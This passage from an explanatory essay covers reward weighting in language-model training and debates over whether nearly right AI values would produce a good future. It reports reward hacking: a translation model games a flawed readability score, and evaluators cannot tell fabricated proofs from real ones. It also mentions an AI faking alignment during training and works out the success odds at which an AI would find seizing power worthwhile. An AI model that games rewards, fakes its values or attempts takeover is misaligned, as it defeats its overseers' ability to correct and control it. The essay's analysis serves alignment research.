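Lu and colleagues also warn that a frontier can have dents, where the curve bends inwards. No weighted sum has its optimum inside a dent, so a small change in the weights can make the best option jump from one side to the other, much as it does on a flat stretch. An agent that could use any policy could fill in a dent by choosing at random between the policies at its two edges, but training a single network may not find that mixture.

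Their plots don't establish how curved the frontiers are, because the points are versions of the model saved during training. The spread between them reflects how far training had progressed as well as how the goals trade off. To measure how much is lost by using the wrong weights, researchers would need to train models to convergence under many sets of weights, then score each model under all the other sets.

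### The weights that training actually uses

The weights a developer sets may differ from the ones that guide training. GRPO generates a group of answers to each question, adds up each answer's rewards, and subtracts the group's average total. It then divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals to get the training signal. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that rewards that vary more between answers have more influence on this signal. If two uncorrelated rewards have equal weights but standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the signal are 0.20 and 0.98.

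Researchers trained models to translate English into Japanese, with equal weights on accuracy and readability. For one Llama model, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The sum of the two scores rose, so training had achieved its stated objective. But the model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, and eventually it stopped writing Japanese at all. A separate language model preferred its translations to those of the untrained model in only 35.6% of comparisons.

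Ichihara and colleagues fixed this by rescaling each reward to the same spread before adding them. Accuracy then rose slightly to 0.66, readability to 0.69, and the judge preferred the new translations 68.8% of the time. Besides the rewards' unequal influence, the original training had a flawed readability measure. It gave 0.99 to a sentence in English, so the model could be rewarded for worthless output.

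Rescaling can also introduce errors. If a group's answers are almost equally accurate, dividing by the small spread in accuracy turns trivial differences into large ones. Monat's car buyer had the same problem when a $200 price gap filled a ten-point scale. Equal influence is right only if the differences within each group matter equally.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that GRPO also discards information. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the first earns nothing, the training signal is the same whether the second earns one point or both. Their method rescales each reward separately, then applies the developer's weights, so an answer that earns both points gets a stronger signal than one that earns a single point. It raised accuracy on a mathematics competition by up to 6.3% over GRPO. *Decomposer* (2026),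 a project to turn musical scores into computer programs, describes the same method as a way to stop high-variance rewards from dominating.

Even after this correction, when one goal was much easier than another, models often pursued the easier one regardless of the weights. Liu, Dong and colleagues got better results by making the easy reward conditional, for example by giving credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. Smaller adjustments to the weights then had more of the intended effect. A conditional reward is no longer a weighted sum of the original scores, so this remedy changed the form of the objective.

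### Letting the weights adapt

Lu and colleagues tested two ways of adjusting rewards during training. The first multiplies the total reward by a number between 0.5 and 2, depending on whether the latest version of the model has pushed the frontier outwards. This doesn't change the ratios between the weights, and under GRPO it should have no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any common multiplier.

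Yet with the accuracy-focused weights, GRPO's accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0%, and with the brevity-focused weights, its answers grew from 650 tokens to 731. If the training code follows the published formulas, these differences must be due to chance. They are larger than most of the changes in accuracy that followed from halving the weight on accuracy.

The second method does change the weights, favouring a goal when improving it would also help the others and when the model still has a lot to learn about it. The weight on brevity quickly fell to about 0.2, and most of what it lost went to accuracy. Under GRPO, the method matched the best fixed weights on accuracy, at 83.6%, with answers of 650 tokens instead of 831. Under REINFORCE, it raised accuracy from 76.4% to 80.2%. Under RLOO, it produced shorter and clearer answers than any of the fixed weights, but was one percentage point less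 accurate than the best of them.

A method that improves every goal helps whatever the true weights are. The RLOO result is different, because whether shorter answers are worth a point of accuracy depends on the weights. The method can't be used to decide this, since its weights are based on what the model can learn, not on what anyone values. Lu and colleagues found that adapting the weights helped little when the goals really conflicted, as they did for Ministral and the newer Llama model.

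Not all adaptive methods transfer well. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025), an adaptive method beat a fixed weighted sum at producing long film reviews with positive sentiment. When Lu and colleagues reimplemented the method for mathematics, its accuracy was at most 38%, about half what fixed weights achieved.

### Optimising harder against the same weights

Developers who train on human feedback can choose how strongly to optimise. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) models this training as exponential tilting, which multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If a model initially gives equal probability to two answers worth 0.51 and 0.49 points, but wrong weights swap their scores, stronger optimisation makes the worse answer more likely.

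| Strength of optimisation | Probability of the worse answer | Value lost compared with right weights (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 0.002 |
| 100 | 88% | 0.015 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.020 |

Stronger optimisation multiplies the loss from the same error by ten, but the loss can't exceed 0.02 points, because the two answers differ by only that much in true value. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that optimisation amplifies errors and gives no such limit, but its argument concerns evaluators that can't tell good work from bad, such as one that gives a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. With such an evaluator, a model that gets better at fabricating proofs can lose nearly all of the proofs' value.

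Gans recommends keeping preferences out of training when they are likely to change, and applying them afterwards to the model's predictions. A hospital could train a model to estimate the probability of a disease, then set the threshold for treatment according to the relative harm of a missed case and an unnecessary treatment. If the hospital later decided it had weighed those harms wrongly, it could move the threshold without retraining the model. Gans adds that building the preferences into training can still be better when users would struggle to apply the right threshold themselves.

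## Would an AI with nearly right values produce a nearly right future?

Some of the people who worry most about advanced AI think that getting its values almost right would not be good enough. Their argument has four premises:

- A powerful enough AI will shape the future and will optimise hard for whatever it values.
- Its values will be slightly wrong.
- Under hard optimisation, slightly different values lead to very different worlds.
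- A world very different from the best one has little value.

If all four premises are true, such an AI would lose most of the value the future could have had. The last two need separate support. An agent that swaps weights of 0.51 and 0.49 moves its whole budget from one good to the other, but loses only 4% of the attainable value.

### Missing values and weak ones

The best-known statement of the idea is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in reliable detail. He imagined minds that each lacked one human value but had almost all the others. A mind without boredom would replay a single excellent experience forever. A mind that cared about feelings but not about what they refer to would feel that it had made discoveries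 and helped friends, without doing either. A mind that placed no value on subjective experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. He claimed that more than one such omission could ruin the future, not that every omission would.

These are all missing values, and a weak value can do far less damage than a missing one. Suppose there are 1,000 equally good kinds of experience, and the value of each rises with the square root of the resources spent on it. The diminishing returns represent boredom, and the best future spreads its resources evenly. An agent with no sense of boredom spends everything on the kind it rates highest and loses 97% of the value. Suppose a second agent has a sense of boredom that is too weak. In its objective, doubling the spending on one kind lowers the worth of the next unit by 16%, instead of the correct 29%, and its weights on the 1,000 kinds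 are also off by about 10% each. This agent spends more on some kinds than on others, but loses only about 2% of the value.

Yudkowsky didn't expect an AI to acquire boredom just by being intelligent. Most maximisers would explore only while exploring helped them find something better, then repeat the best option they had found. His essay is therefore mainly a warning that an AI may lack some human values altogether.

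Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that Yudkowsky's conclusion needs a further step, because a future that nobody has optimised for human values might still contain a fair amount of what people want. He suggested that even a decent world uses resources, and that most goals would give an AI some other use for them. But an AI that holds every human value, with diminishing returns on each, has a reason to spend some resources on all of them.

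### Learned values and the chance to correct them

The researcher Katja Grace raised doubts about the argument in 2019. She noted that the usual examples involve a person trying to write down all human values and forgetting one, such as consciousness. Someone describing a face in words might likewise forget the nostrils, but a machine-learning system's imperfect impression of a face usually looks very much like a face. Grace guessed that learned values would be wrong in this milder way.

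A commenter proposed testing her analogy by finding the image that a classifier rates as most catlike and checking whether it looks like a cat. The commenter then quoted research in which optimising an image to excite a network's neurons produced noise and meaningless high-frequency patterns. A system can therefore judge ordinary examples well and still give its highest score to something worthless, which is the kind of rare, enormous error that Demski feared. Another commenter questioned whether the errors would be small, because if an AI only pretends to share its designers' values during training, nothing in the training keeps its real values close to theirs.

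Grace also questioned the assumption that an AI would take over abruptly and keep its values forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can keep modifying them, and the outcome depends on whether the corrections keep pace. The world already contains many agents with somewhat wrong values, including corporations, and law and social pressure partly restrain them. Even if an AI's slightly wrong values became permanent, Grace thought the result might be "a wondrous utopia, just not the very best". One commenter worried about that outcome because the arrival of advanced AI might be humanity's last good chance to get its values right.

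### Close by what measure?

John Wentworth replied to Grace that nobody knows how to measure the distance between two sets of values. Two descriptions of a good future that seem almost identical to people may be far apart in an AI's internal representation, and the reverse is also possible. Changes to values that seem small to people might therefore lose little value, while changes that are small in the AI's representation lose a lot.

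The results so far support him. An agent could be called nearly right if its weights on a shared list of non-negative attributes are within 10% of the correct ones, and such an agent keeps at least 82% of the attainable value. Langlois's agent could also be called nearly right if the error is measured as distance along a line, since it went to the point 0.999 instead of 1, but it earned nothing.

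Wentworth later suggested choosing the measure to suit the scenario. If one AI takes over suddenly, the measure should probably reflect which outcomes that AI treats as similar. If AI-run companies gradually come to dominate the economy, it may need to reflect which outcomes are similarly profitable.

Turner thought participants in the debate also had to specify how the AI acts and who else shapes the outcome. He described fragility as how much the value of the outcome changes when the motives of important agents change in a given way. A maximiser and a quantiliser, which picks at random from among its better options, could act very differently on the same flawed objective.

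In the example of the clinic that needs both staff and medicines, an agent that maximises a weighted sum of the two spends its whole budget on staff, which leaves the clinic worth nothing. If the agent instead picks at random from the tenth of possible budget splits that it scores highest, it keeps 41% of the attainable value on average.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed that many people expect value to be less fragile when several AIs share power, but he had not seen a strong explanation of why. The clinic example suggests a possible explanation. Suppose two agents each control half the budget, one with weights of 0.51 for staff and 0.49 for medicines, and the other with the reverse. The first buys only staff and the second only medicines, so together they reach the best possible outcome. This works only if their errors point in opposite directions, which is less likely if they had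 the same training. They must also supply the same clinic, because a clinic with only staff and a clinic with only medicines are both worthless. Carlsmith describes a similar outcome, in which AIs divide up the universe and fill their portions with different kinds of office supplies.

Carlsmith also examined the general argument that extreme optimisation makes small differences in values matter. Two objectives may agree closely over the options people normally consider, but a powerful optimiser searches a far larger space, where they may diverge. He didn't think this argument or Yudkowsky's examples established when value is fragile and when it isn't. The proportional guarantee covers one case in which the objectives can't diverge in this way, however large the search, because the limit on the error applies to every option.

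### How an AI would rule and whether it would try to

Carlsmith distinguished how good an AI's actions would be after it took over the world from its motive for taking over. The fragility of human values bears directly on how good those actions would be, but it matters less to the motive if taking over is very easy. An AI that expected a human-run world to give it 99% of what it wanted might still seize power to get the remaining 1%. An AI whose rule people would like might also seize power.

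If taking over is risky, the AI has to compare the gamble with what it would get by leaving people in charge. If its values differ slightly from people's and both are fragile, the world people would build will be worth little by the AI's values, so it will have more to gain from trying to take over.

The proportional guarantee can be used to quantify this comparison, because it also holds when the two sets of weights are exchanged. If each of the AI's weights is within 10% of the human one, a world that people had fully optimised would give the AI at least 82% of what it could get by ruling alone. If a failed attempt to take control would leave it with nothing, trying would be worthwhile only with at least an 82% chance of success. If it valued the human-run world at only 1% of its own ideal, any chance above 1% would be enough.

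People might not optimise the world as well as an AI could, which would lower the 82% threshold. Other considerations could raise it. Carlsmith noted that an AI may object to some of the steps a takeover requires, and that people could make the peaceful option more attractive by credibly committing to share power.

### Futures that nobody aims at

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, is about the future in general, not just what an AI does. It defines a best feasible future as one at least as good as 99.99% of the ways things could go. A mostly great future has at least half the value of a best feasible one, and a *eutopia* has at least 90%. Extinction has a value of zero. One future is more than twice as good as a second if a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of extinction is better than the second for certain.

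MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that, on most plausible moral views, very few futures would be mostly great if nobody tried harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome. They call these views *fussy*, and more tolerant ones *easygoing*. An AI with nearly right values would be trying very hard to bring about something close to the best outcome, so their conclusion doesn't imply that it would fail. They also point out that someone who aims for a mostly great future could reach one even if few futures are mostly great.

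MacAskill and Moorhouse's main example of a fussy view is that value is linear in resources, so twice as many flourishing lives are twice as good. On this view, a mostly great future must use most of the resources within reach, which include about 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. A mostly great future must also put those resources to nearly the best use, because a few uses are probably far better than all the rest. As evidence, they cite a survey in which more than half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

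Small errors in the weights don't stop an AI with linear values from meeting these demands. It would still try to use every galaxy. When some uses are far better than others, its choice is safer, because errors of up to 10% can reverse the order of two uses only if one is less than about 22% better than the other. If the best use is twice as good as the next, the AI picks it and loses nothing. An AI whose values had the wrong shape, such as one that placed no value on expanding beyond a single galaxy, would fail to meet the demand for scale.

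A future can also fall far short of the best and still be very good. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value as barren or hollow, because today's world with all the harm and pain removed might score no higher. Grace's wondrous utopia could therefore lose almost all the attainable value on a linear view.

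### Upper limits on value

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, living mostly on a restored Earth, with almost no suffering. On a linear view of value, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guarantee of this utopia. Many people find that conclusion fanatical. An upper limit on value can avoid it, depending on what the limit applies to.

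If the upper limit on value applies to the whole universe, value is still close to linear in practice for humanity. The universe is so large that it probably contains many other civilisations, so humanity can change the total only slightly, and almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. For example, suppose total value is x/(x + 100), which never exceeds 1, and humanity can add up to 100 units to x. If nobody else exists, half of humanity's resources produce two-thirds of the value it could add. If other civilisations have already produced a million units, half of humanity's resources produce almost exactly half of that value.

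The limit might instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. That limit would also have to be low, or humanity would never get near it and value would again be roughly linear. MacAskill and Moorhouse then distinguish two ways of combining good and bad. One converts total good and total bad into value separately, each with its own limit, and then subtracts the bad from the good. The other subtracts first and converts only the remainder.

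The table compares them for a civilisation spread over 10²² stars. It uses the formula x/(x + 1), where x is the number of stars' worth of good or bad, so a utopia around a single star gets halfway to the limit.

| Stars put to bad use | Value if good and bad count separately | Value if they are netted first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Almost half, leaving one star's worth of net good | 0.00 | 0.50 |

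When good and bad are counted separately, one bad star in 10²² halves the total value. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that badness may have no limit, in which case an even smaller fraction of bad stars could spoil the result.

This makes the outcome extremely sensitive to bad stars, but not to the weight on badness. Suppose an AI holds this view but underweights badness by 10%. It values removing the bad star at 0.45 instead of 0.50, and adding another good star at almost nothing, so it still removes the bad star and no value is lost. An AI that simply subtracted bad from good would keep the bad star if that made room for two more good ones. Even with perfect weights, it would lose half the value because its value function had the wrong shape.

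When value is linear, weight errors matter more for trade-offs between happiness and suffering, because the proportional guarantee fails once bads can nearly cancel goods. The danger is greatest where suffering is an unavoidable by-product of happiness. An AI that could remove the suffering using few resources would do so even if it gave suffering slightly too little weight.

The views that MacAskill and Moorhouse find to be easygoing put a low limit on the difference humanity makes, and subtract bad from good before applying that limit. They consider this class of views narrow and implausible. A single star can decide whether a civilisation is worth nothing or is mostly great (see the last row of the table). If badness has no comparable limit, even a small chance of a terrible future can also make extinction look preferable.

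A commenter on a summary of the essay proposed another easygoing view, that value is average welfare multiplied by a function of population that levels off, so adding one more happy galaxy to countless others hardly changes the total. One of the essay's authors agreed that this avoids the sudden jump, but replied that the view would still be nearly linear unless it counted only humanity's contribution, and would probably favour early extinction.

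### Value as a product

MacAskill and Moorhouse also offer a simple model of why good futures might be rare. They suppose that the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With five factors, the average value is 1/32, or about 0.03. Only one future in a thousand exceeds 0.48, and only 1.6% reach half that, because one low factor makes the whole product low.

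The factors in this model measure what is achieved and leave out what anyone was trying to achieve. A 10% shortfall in a factor is very different from a 10% error in its weight, because the model multiplies the factors and the weights are exponents. Suppose an AI divides a fixed budget among factors that should count equally, and each factor is proportional to the money it gets. If the AI overweights half the factors by 10% and underweights the other half by 10%, it spends slightly too much on the first half and slightly too little on the second.

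| Number of factors | Value kept if every factor falls 10% short | Value kept if the weights are 10% off |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (with one weight correct) | 59% | 98% |
| 20 | 12% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 61% |

With five factors, the misweighted AI keeps nearly all the value. Its losses grow with the number of factors, and at 500 it would keep only 8%. The proportional guarantee doesn't prevent this because it covers sums, not products. In every row, the weight errors do no more harm than wasting half a percent of the budget, but a product of hundreds of factors is extremely sensitive to the size of the budget.

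The number of factors is disputed. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that if there are hundreds, the average future might be 10⁻²⁰ as valuable as a near-best one. Improving the future could then be astronomically more important than ensuring humanity's survival. The critique also calls it a major mistake to restrict the factors to values between 0 and 1, because the model then cannot represent futures worse than extinction.

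A commenter on the summary argued that if value depends on getting a long list of factors right, fixing one still leaves many others wrong, so most of what is worth protecting lies in worlds where things tend to go right together. One of the authors replied that this is a problem with 100 factors but perhaps not with five, and that people could try to make the factors more correlated. If all five factors were always equal, the average future would be worth 1/6 instead of 1/32, even though no single factor would be any better on average. An AI that pursued all five would probably raise them together.

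### Small differences in theory

The earlier calculations in which small errors did little harm assumed that the AI's values and the right values cover the same attributes and measure each one the same way. Two moral theories can look nearly identical and still differ enormously in the weight they give to particular worlds.

For example, if the right values treat all times alike, an AI that discounted the future by only 0.1% a year would give anything that happens in 10,000 years about 1/22,000 of the weight it should have. The AI would use up resources early, even if they could support far more good later.

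A small change in a theory can even change whether an outcome counts as good or bad. Under some theories of population ethics, adding a life makes the world better only if that life's wellbeing exceeds a critical level. If the level is zero, a trillion lives with a wellbeing of 1 add a trillion units of value, but if it is 1.1, they subtract 100 billion.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, applies this point to people who agree on classical utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome has the greatest total happiness. They would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences have the most of it, and which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently. According to the essay, if moral truths don't exist independently of what people prefer, there is no reason to expect people to reach the same answers, even after long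 reflection.

In terms of weights, each physical arrangement that could support happiness is then a separate attribute. Suppose an AI's favourite arrangement produces 1% as much happiness as the best one. The AI may give "happiness" exactly the right weight, but if it fills every galaxy with that arrangement, it loses 99% of the value. The fat tails that limited the loss from small errors now increase it, because an arrangement chosen for the wrong reasons is likely to produce far less happiness than the best one.

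This is the most serious objection to taking comfort in small weight errors, and it again raises Wentworth's question of how to measure distance. Present agreement on values is weak evidence that an AI's errors would be small by the measure that matters. Forethought points out that people with different theories of wellbeing all favour health and wealth, because these help with almost any goal. Once a civilisation has plenty of both, optimising for bliss and optimising for satisfied preferences might lead to completely different futures. Similarly, a language model's answers about familiar outcomes reveal little about how it would rank arrangements of matter that nobody has imagined.

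### Compromise between value systems

If an AI's values differ from people's, the two sides can compromise instead of one taking everything. *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of animal welfare advocates and deep ecologists, who disagree about suffering in the wild. If they fight, each side has an even chance of getting everything or nothing, with an expected value of 50. If they agree to reduce suffering in the ways that disturb nature least, each side gets 60 for certain. Both sides gain from compromise here because the trade-off frontier between their values bulges outwards, as it usually does unless the two sets of values are complete opposites.

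The bulge is largest when the two sides want different things. *Stratified Utopia* describes a future in which the region around Earth goes to everyday values, which need only modest resources, and the distant galaxies go to values that are linear in resources. Each side might get 99% of what it wants. The frontier is then nearly square, so the weights hardly matter. Even an AI that weighted one side nine times as heavily as the other would leave the other with at least 90% of what it could have had. The essay puts the likelihood of something like this future at about 5%. The arrangement could fail if one set of values dominates when the resources are divided, if everyday values come to require distant galaxies too, or if misaligned AIs compete for them.

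Compromise between two linear views achieves less. Forethought suggests that people who hold them might create beings who are both blissful and wise, but doubts that one arrangement could be nearly the best by both standards. Similar views may even gain less from trade than dissimilar ones. Two people who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods have little to offer each other, while either could easily strike a bargain with an environmentalist. An AI with almost the right theory of happiness but the wrong favourite arrangement would be in the same position as the worshippers.

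Bargaining also allows threats. A group that doesn't care about suffering could threaten to cause it to extract resources from groups that do care, and carrying out even a few such threats could cancel much of the good in the future. After weighing these arguments, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5% to 10% of what it might be, up from his earlier estimate of below 1%.

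Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a larger gain for linear views. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy, and they all value private projects, such as simulations of themselves, a thousand times as much as some good that everyone shares. Acting separately, each person spends everything on private projects. If they all agree to fund the shared good instead, each person gives up one galaxy's worth of private projects and gets a million galaxies' worth of the shared good, which is a thousandfold gain by that person's own values. Even a very small weight on a shared good can therefore be enough to determine how the whole universe is used.

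The gain depends on having many owners, since a lone dictator with the same values would fund only private projects. It also depends on stopping people from enjoying the shared good without paying for it. Forethought thinks taxation could do this, but finds it surprisingly hard to do through voluntary contracts. If people devote a fixed share of their wealth to shared goods whatever the price, as many seem to do today, coordination doesn't increase spending on them.

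People may also coordinate on something narrower than the good that most of them share. Suppose a billion nationalists value their nation's benefit at 0.01 per unit, and all ten billion people, including the nationalists, value a shared good at 0.0001 per unit. Each nationalist gains ten times as much from a deal with fellow nationalists as from a deal with everyone. Even a universal agreement would be only as valuable as the good it funded. Conceptions of pleasure, beauty and consciousness may differ greatly in value, and an agreement that lets a tiny shared weight have a large effect would do the same for a mistake that everyone shared.
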